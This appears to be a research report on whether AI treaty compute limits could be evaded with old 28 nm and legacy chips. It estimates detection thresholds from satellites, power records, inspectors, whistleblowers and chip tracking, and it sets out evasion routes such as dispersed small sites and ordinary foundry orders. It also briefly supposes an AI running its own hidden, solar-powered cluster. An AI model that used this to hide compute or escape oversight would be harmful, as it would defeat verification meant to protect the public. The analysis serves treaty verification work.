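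In a post explaining its numbers, MIRI says it would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model either, so MIRI set its limit below the number used to train the best models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10^24. MIRI also wanted a margin for better training methods, since it expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force.

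The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

Al Ramiah and colleagues favour counting operations because the measure is objective and regulators can apply it before a run begins. They argue that tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody has thought of, though such tests could help an expert panel decide when to lower the limit. Existing laws are looser. A commenter on MIRI's post noted that extra obligations begin at 10^25 operations under the EU's AI Act and 10^26 under California's SB 53, and suspected that both numbers were chosen for political feasibility.

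### Would the treaties cover 28 nm chips?

A ban on large training runs applies whatever chips a developer uses. But enforcement depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are, so it matters which chips a treaty requires them to track.

Scher and colleagues define "advanced computer chips" as those made on a 28 nm process or a newer one, and treat AI chips as a subset of these. All three 28 nm cases would therefore count. The definition of AI chips also includes hardware repurposed for AI, so it would cover the K80.

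Their limit on cluster size applies to memory as well as speed, which makes it much stricter for old chips. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. A K80 die has 12 GB, so 107 of them would exceed the limit. Together, those dies have less than a third of one H100's 16-bit throughput. The TPU has 8 GB, so its limit would be 160 chips, or about 7 H100e.

A 45 nm chip, however, falls outside the definition. According to the commentary on the draft, any chips able to train or run AI need monitoring if there are enough of them, but the articles contain no such rule. The gap wouldn't matter at the scale of Colossus 2, because a 45 nm cluster would need 35 GW. But a run of 10^24 operations in 180 days would take only about 5 MW and 390 wafers at 45 nm, or 10 to 13 MW and 1,600 wafers at 90 nm. The drafters could close the gap by removing the process node from the definition and relying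 on speed and memory.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips, so designing a modern accelerator for a 28 nm process could itself break the treaty.

Other proposals are less likely to cover old hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adopts the US export-control criteria, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size and whether the maker markets it for data centers. The score for total performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800, the TPU 736, the chip in the training-chip case 368 and a K80 die about 90. The lowest score covered by the October 2023 version of the US rules was 1,600. The criteria apply to each chip separately, so a builder could assemble any number of slow chips without meeting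 them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose putting controls inside new high-performance chips and tracking the specialised tools and parts used to make them. Neither measure would do much about a 28 nm accelerator with ordinary memory. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether other chips could be used to break a treaty. They say that both plans with a 10^27 limit include a register of chip locations. That register would have to cover old accelerators for the limits on cluster speed to work against a 28 nm cluster.

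### How fast the requirement falls

Any fixed target becomes easier to reach as developers find better training methods and prepare better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If the factor is r, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ r^t

The estimates of r vary widely:

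| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Initial training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 times (95% interval) |
| MIRI (2025) | All training of language models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times (80% interval for the next year) |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, a best guess from many studies | 10 times | 2 to 50 times (80% interval) |

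*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the first of these as a halving every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). For inference, it gives a rate of 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives about 3 times a year.

The higher estimate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that each set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The median of those lines gives 16 times a year, while a weighted average gives 60. Anson Ho warns in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that such lines often rest on a handful of models. Ho's best guess of 10 times a year includes the later stages of training, which earlier studies mostly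 left out.

These rates lead to very different hardware requirements after a few years. The 10^25 example takes 70,000 training chips and 32 MW today. At 3 times a year, the same capability would take 2,600 chips and 1.2 MW in three years. At 10 times a year, it would take 70 chips and 32 kW, if the model still fitted in their memory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

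A small cluster may not get the full benefit of better algorithms, though. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16, so the gain grew with the size of the run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that better algorithms may stop helping someone whose compute doesn't grow. But it adds that researchers with limited compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as some academic groups already do.

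Better data often comes from larger models too. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a big one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. A developer with a small cluster can use distillation only after someone else has trained the big model.

### Does the larger cluster stay ahead?

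The same progress also helps whoever owns more chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that if everyone can use a better method, those with the most compute may still have the most capable models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested how much compute matters, using data on 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The best model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But the compute required to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. The data ends in March 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models have since improved a lot without much growth in training compute, so the frontier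 may now depend less on scale.

The reference cluster has about 680 times the compute of the cluster in the 10^25 example. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, and the gain were the same at every scale, the small cluster would need about six years of progress to match what the reference cluster can train today. At 10 times a year, it would need just under three. Over the same period, the reference cluster's effective compute would also grow by a factor of about 680, even if its owner bought no more chips.

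Whether that lead offers any protection depends on what the smaller cluster is for. A state competing for the best models gains little from a small 28 nm cluster, because its rival stays ahead. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. The better model might help with defence, but Scher and colleagues expect at least some attacks to be much cheaper than the defences against them. Under a treaty, better models would help even less, because the countries that obey it would have stopped training larger ones. This is why Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as chips.

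### Running a model someone else has trained

Many goals require no training at all. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models total about 1 terabyte (TB). The chips also need room for each request's key-value cache, so suppose they have 1,280 GB in total. On Google's first TPU, that would take:

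1,280 GB ÷ 8 GB = 160 TPUs

160 × 220 W = 35 kW

Two wafers would supply the chips, and they would fit in four ordinary racks.

Their speed depends on how much of the model they have to read for each token. Large open models usually have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights at a time. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, used about 32 billion of its trillion weights per token. With 8-bit weights, that is 32 GB per token. The table assumes that the chips hold different layers and work in turn, with other requests keeping the rest of them busy:

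| | First TPU | K80 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or dies for 1,280 GB | 160 | 107 | 16 |
| IT power | 35 kW | 25 kW | 23 kW |
| Tokens per second for one request | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Tokens per second for all requests | 170 | 530 | 1,700 |

These are upper limits, because they ignore the network and the time needed to read the caches. Google built the TPU before the transformer existed, and it is poorly suited to the step in which a transformer compares the words of a text with one another. It would need either help from its host processors or a modified design.

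The K80 needs less power than the TPU for this job because the number of chips depends on memory, and each K80 die has more of it. For the same peak throughput, the K80 would need 17 times as much power as the TPU. The K80's power for this job is also close to the H100's, so the main drawback of using old chips is that they are slower. At one token per second, a TPU cluster would take about a day to write a short novel, but it could write about 160 at once.

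An AI without human suppliers could power the TPU cluster with solar panels. At a PUE of 1.4, the cluster would need 49 kW, which about 400 kW of panels could supply on average, given enough batteries. One more wafer would provide enough spare chips for about ten years at an 8% annual failure rate. But even with robots for repairs, the AI would be far from self-sufficient, because 170 tokens per second is too few to run an industrial economy.

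The low hardware requirement means that a treaty's limits on training have to work the first time. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep running existing models, which they don't consider dangerous enough to ban. If someone trained a dangerous model and its weights spread, inspectors would have to look for clusters of this size, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult. A cluster of 107 K80 dies would be just over the draft's memory limit, but storing the weights in 4-bit form would bring it well under.

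## Whether such a facility could go unnoticed

A 28 nm cluster matching Colossus 2 would be much too large to hide on one site, but one equivalent to a few hundred H100s might escape notice. Published research suggests that satellites can find most data centers above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to conceal them. That much power would run the equivalent of about 11,600 H100s at Colossus 2's efficiency, 2,100 in the integer case and 500 in the training-chip case. Old chips therefore make a running cluster easier to find. But the hardware could be easier to obtain unnoticed, because most plans for tracking AI hardware focus on advanced chips. Totals without a named source are this report's own calculations.

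### What gives a data center away

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center that uses more power needs more cooling equipment. At most modern AI sites, this equipment stands beside the building or on its roof, and from above it looks like rows of boxes with fans. Epoch AI looks for this equipment together with a row of backup generators and a substation, where high-voltage lines reach the site. The combination distinguishes a data center from a warehouse or factory of the same size.

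An analyst needs images with pixels of 50 cm or smaller to recognise these features, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, imaging a country the size of China once would cost about $140 million (9.6 million km² × $15). A large government could afford to do that regularly, but a research group has to know roughly where to look.

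Satellite images reveal a data center's construction more easily than its operation. Free images with 10-metre pixels show land clearing. Before a building has a roof, its foundations can indicate how many rows of racks it will hold. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, construction yards for a 100 MW data center were visible in May 2024, five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Once the roof is on, little changes from one image to the next. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers satellites better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one.

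Neighbours also notice activity at such sites. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis. Photographs taken in spring 2025 on a flight commissioned to check the site showed 35, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

Searches often start with documents and then move to images. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and databases, then looks for permits. Backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which may list their number and capacity. Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report, for example. Its researchers then searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Without the report, they would have had to search a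 much larger area.

### From fans to megawatts

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it can estimate the power from the cooling equipment. Its researchers fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up predict how much heat it can remove. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

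The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW using standard conversion factors. In cases where Epoch AI had only less direct figures for comparison, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. Product specifications suggest that the model's errors could be as large as a factor of two.

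The method can fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter, but that wouldn't apply to old chips in low-density racks.

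Cooling estimates are also little help in detecting a small cluster inside a large known site. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 could be wrong by hundreds of megawatts, so it could not reveal an extra 10 MW there.

Epoch AI's database covers 46% of the world's AI compute. It concentrates on the largest sites, mainly in the United States, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the other 54% isn't necessarily hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier count in which Epoch AI located 15% of 20.2 million AI chips. Because that figure is a share of chips rather than compute, comparing it with the 46% doesn't show how much the search has improved.

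It is easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to specific companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit covers only the AI chips Epoch AI counted. Accelerators from a 28 nm fab would be additional, and nobody has made a similar count of them.

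### The smallest site that satellites can find

The 10 MW figure comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four small sites are very little evidence, and none of them was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were 20, for example, a classifier that finds 86% of such sites would have a 5% chance of finding them all (0.86^20).

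A search could also produce many false alarms. If it covered a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads to check.

There are physical reasons to expect a limit near 10 MW, though. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A modern 10 MW cluster fits in about 2,000 m², and buildings that small rarely have either. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

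At 1 MW, a data center typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning, which 43% of US commercial buildings have. Better cameras wouldn't help much in spotting one that small, because nothing on the outside is unusual.

Cooling equipment might be a slightly weaker clue for a facility that uses old chips. A 10 MW facility would need about 900 racks at 11 kW each, compared with 100 racks at the 100 kW each of some modern AI facilities. The same cooling equipment would therefore serve a larger building, where it would stand out less.

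Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites nobody is trying to hide are detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, which they treat as equivalent to 10 MW. They think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

They describe the effect of concealment as very uncertain, and they don't cover legal obstacles to inspection or what happens after someone detects a violation. They also point out that the 10,000 figure depends on one open-source analysis. Clymer's work shows that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites would escape a more determined search. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than researchers publish.

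### What 10 MW of old chips can do

Satellites detect the equipment that supports the chips, so their detection limit is measured in megawatts. Dividing a limit of 10 MW by the power each type of hardware needs per H100e gives the most compute that fits below it. The training column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

| Hardware | IT power per H100e | H100e in 10 MW | Training operations in 180 days | 10 MW sites to match Colossus 2 |
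|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 0.86 kW | 11,600 | 7×10^25 | 95 |
| Horinger, 7 nm | 2.1 kW | 4,800 | 3×10^25 | 230 |
| Integer case | 4.7 kW | 2,100 | none | 520 |
| Training-chip case | 20 kW | 500 | 3×10^24 | 2,200 |
| Graphics-chip case, dies alone | 53 kW | 190 | 1×10^24 | 5,800 |
| Graphics-chip case, with servers | 81 kW | 120 | 8×10^23 | 8,900 |

These figures treat the 10 MW as IT power. If the 10 MW includes cooling, the compute and the training operations fall by almost 30% at a PUE of 1.4.

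Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of about 10 to 100 MW. Measured in compute, that range shrinks in the same way, to 2,100–21,000 H100e in the integer case and 500–5,000 in the training-chip case. A single site that fully matched Colossus 2 would be 52 times the top of the range in the integer case and about 220 times in the training-chip case.

A cluster below the limit could still break a strict treaty. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on runs above 10^24 operations. In the training-chip case, the cluster would exceed that threshold in about two months. It would need almost 20 months to exceed a threshold of 10^25, which a modern cluster with the same power could reach in less than a month.

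The difference in computing power per megawatt will grow as new chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100 equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 8,400 per 10 MW. For late 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 23,000 per 10 MW. A 28 nm cluster could improve only through better design, so anyone able to get new chips would have even less reason to hide a cluster of 28 nm chips.

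### Electricity records, inspectors and informants

Electricity records could also help locate such a facility, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, paper mills and chip fabs also run constantly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A utility would therefore notice a 10 MW load, but couldn't tell from the load what the building was for. A 0.1 MW load wouldn't stand out, because the United States alone has millions of comparable customers.

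Scher and Thiergart doubt that secret data centers can be found by their power use. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and think a state could probably hide a cluster of that size. The same compute would take 24 MW in the integer case, 99 MW in the training-chip case and about 400 MW with K80s, so their argument is much weaker for old chips. It still applies to smaller clusters of old chips, such as one drawing 35 kW to run a large open-weight model on first-generation TPUs.

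Scher and Thiergart note that AI data centers are also hard to distinguish from others in satellite images. This matters more for old chips because they would work in ordinary low-density racks. A state might find it easier to pass off a cluster as a normal cloud data center than to hide the building. At full scale, the integer case would take 520 sites of 10 MW each. Scher and Thiergart think roughly that many data centers above 10 MW exist worldwide, so the expansion would attract attention.

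Only someone inside the building can confirm what the chips are. Inspectors could count them, install cameras and compare the power they should draw with the power the site uses. Scher and Thiergart warn that this power comparison is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, because their efficiency differs. An error in the comparison also matters more if the undeclared chips are new, because an unexplained 10 MW could run 11,600 H100e of modern hardware but only 500 H100e of 28 nm hardware in the training-chip case.

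*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters as supplementary methods, because a violator could evade them. Inspectors need a lead before they can choose a building. Suppliers may provide one, since a data center needs many specialised components besides chips. Evading one detection method can also expose a builder to another, because the extra work usually requires contractors who might reveal the project.

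Baker and colleagues put more trust in people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need no new technology and could start quickly. They count 287 names in the published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Baker and colleagues say nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state that uses a small, carefully vetted and closely watched group.

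Using old chips would increase the number of people who know about the facility. A full match would need chip designers, foundry staff, assembly workers and builders, as well as the 270 technicians on duty in the integer case. But the 45,000 TPUs at a 10 MW site would have only about ten hardware faults a day at Meta's rate, which one technician could handle.

Automation would further reduce the number of people who could report the facility. Baker and colleagues expect AI to replace some of the engineers who might otherwise do so, but think managers and maintenance staff would probably remain. An AI that ran its own cluster would have the fewest human witnesses, but it would still need people for construction and repairs until it had capable robots.

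No single method is foolproof, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out, but several together can catch sites that one would miss. If three methods each missed half of all sites, and their misses were unrelated, one site in eight would escape all three. In practice, the misses are partly related, because a small site has less cooling, uses less power and employs fewer people, so it is harder to detect by several methods at once.

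### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than search for data centers, partly because data centers are hard to detect. They also point out that most data centers have no AI chips, some hold government secrets that no state would let foreigners inspect, and developers can split training among smaller sites. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it is made and follow it to its destination.

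The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on the same concentration. They consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. To find chips already in use, they would use supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Old chips undermine chip tracking because far more companies can make them, and they don't require EUV machines, HBM or advanced packaging, the bottlenecks that make tracking feasible. The Federation of American Scientists notes that US sanctions have not undermined China's production at 28 nm and older. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about monitoring known chips partly because they leave out old and general-purpose ones, which lack built-in security features.

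A treaty can extend its rules to 28 nm chips, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, but inspectors would then have to monitor a large industry whose output goes mostly into cars, appliances and other ordinary goods. Graphics chips bought years earlier would be even harder to trace, because no tracking scheme recorded them.

Registering buildings by their power could close part of this gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest a register of data centers that have no AI chips but could later hold them, perhaps covering every site above 1 MW, of which there are thousands or tens of thousands. Under a 1 MW limit, an unregistered site could hold about 1,200 H100e of modern chips, but only 210 in the integer case and 50 in the training-chip case. The rule would therefore be strictest for the hardware that chip tracking is most likely to miss. It would still depend on owners registering honestly or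 on a way to find unregistered sites.

### A secret fab or an ordinary order

Koopmanschap and Barten believe a covert fab couldn't make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. A covert fab would become more feasible if less compute were enough to break a treaty, but they still expect it to be easier to find than the data center it supplied. Scher and Thiergart also consider a covert supply chain very difficult to build. Satellites can detect fab construction, and there are few enough experts in chip design and manufacture that governments could check where they work.

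A 28 nm fab is simpler than a leading-edge one, but a $5 billion project like Nexchip's new line is still conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips. New machines would be easier to track than the many already installed in mature fabs.

But few builders would need a secret fab, because existing fabs could make the chips among their normal orders:

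| | Integer case | Training-chip case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for a 10 MW site | 360 | 470 |
| Share of one month's output from Nexchip's line | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Wafers per month for a full match, over three years | 5,300 | 28,000 |
| Share of Nexchip's line | 10% | 51% |
| Share of Chinese logic capacity at 20 nm and older | 0.3% | 1.5% |

An order for a few hundred wafers is unremarkable. Even the orders for the full integer case, if spread over three years, would look like those for a successful commercial product. The training-chip case would take half of a large production line, which the foundry's managers and other customers would certainly notice, though they might not know what the chips were for.

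The foundry would at least know the design. One person with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because the change requires several approvals, leaves records and shows up in physical tests. A new accelerator should leave at least as many traces. An engineer could easily recognise the TPU's grid of 65,536 identical arithmetic units in a layout. But ordinary companies design AI chips too, so the layout alone wouldn't show that the buyer intended to break a treaty.

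A large project would be easier to detect at later stages of production. The servers for the full integer case would take about a seventh of world output for three years, while a single 10 MW site would need only about 11,000 servers, less than 0.1% of one year's output. Auditing foundries and server makers could therefore expose an attempt to match Colossus 2, but probably not a cluster small enough to escape detection by satellite.

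### Many small sites

A builder could try to keep every site below the limit. Scher and Thiergart give the example of training on 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one site with 100,000. Even if that cost 30% more, a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

With old chips, the same strategy requires many more sites. Suppose that outsiders have the same small chance of finding each site in a given year and that the discoveries are independent. The chance that all the sites stay hidden is:

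chance that all stay hidden = (1 − chance of finding one site)^(number of sites)

For a full match made up of 10 MW sites, this gives:

| Chance of finding any one site in a year | 95 sites, modern chips | 520 sites, integer case | 2,200 sites, training-chip case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 59% | 11% |
| 1% | 38% | 0.5% | practically zero |

Nobody has measured the chance of finding one site, so the two values are only examples. Treating each site's discovery as independent is also unrealistic. The sites would share suppliers, managers and a chip design, so discovering one could lead investigators to others, but a government that can keep one site secret may also be able to hide the rest. The builder might also lose little if outsiders found a few sites but failed to connect them to a larger project.

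Training sites would also have to exchange data throughout the run, which would be another clue. Inference mostly doesn't require this, so spreading the hardware across sites suits the integer case better.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest precedent, since they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW per site, and the largest reach 500 MW. Anyone searching for AI clusters by electricity use would have to tell them apart from these mines.

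Heat can draw attention to a smaller site without revealing its purpose. In 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided a building they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected heat. Inside, they found an unlicensed cryptocurrency mine with about 100 machines running on stolen electricity. A utility would have less reason to investigate an operator who paid for the electricity.

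China's hidden Bitcoin mines suggest that dispersed sites can add up to a large total. The government banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but by early 2022 data from mining companies again placed about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining there. That probably took 2 to 3 GW, roughly half the IT power of the integer case. Some local officials may have known about the mines and tolerated them, so this doesn't prove that so much computing can escape a determined government. But a treaty inspector could face a government that was helping to hide the sites. Researchers could estimate the size of China's hidden mining only because miners have to connect to a shared public network, which an AI cluster doesn't.
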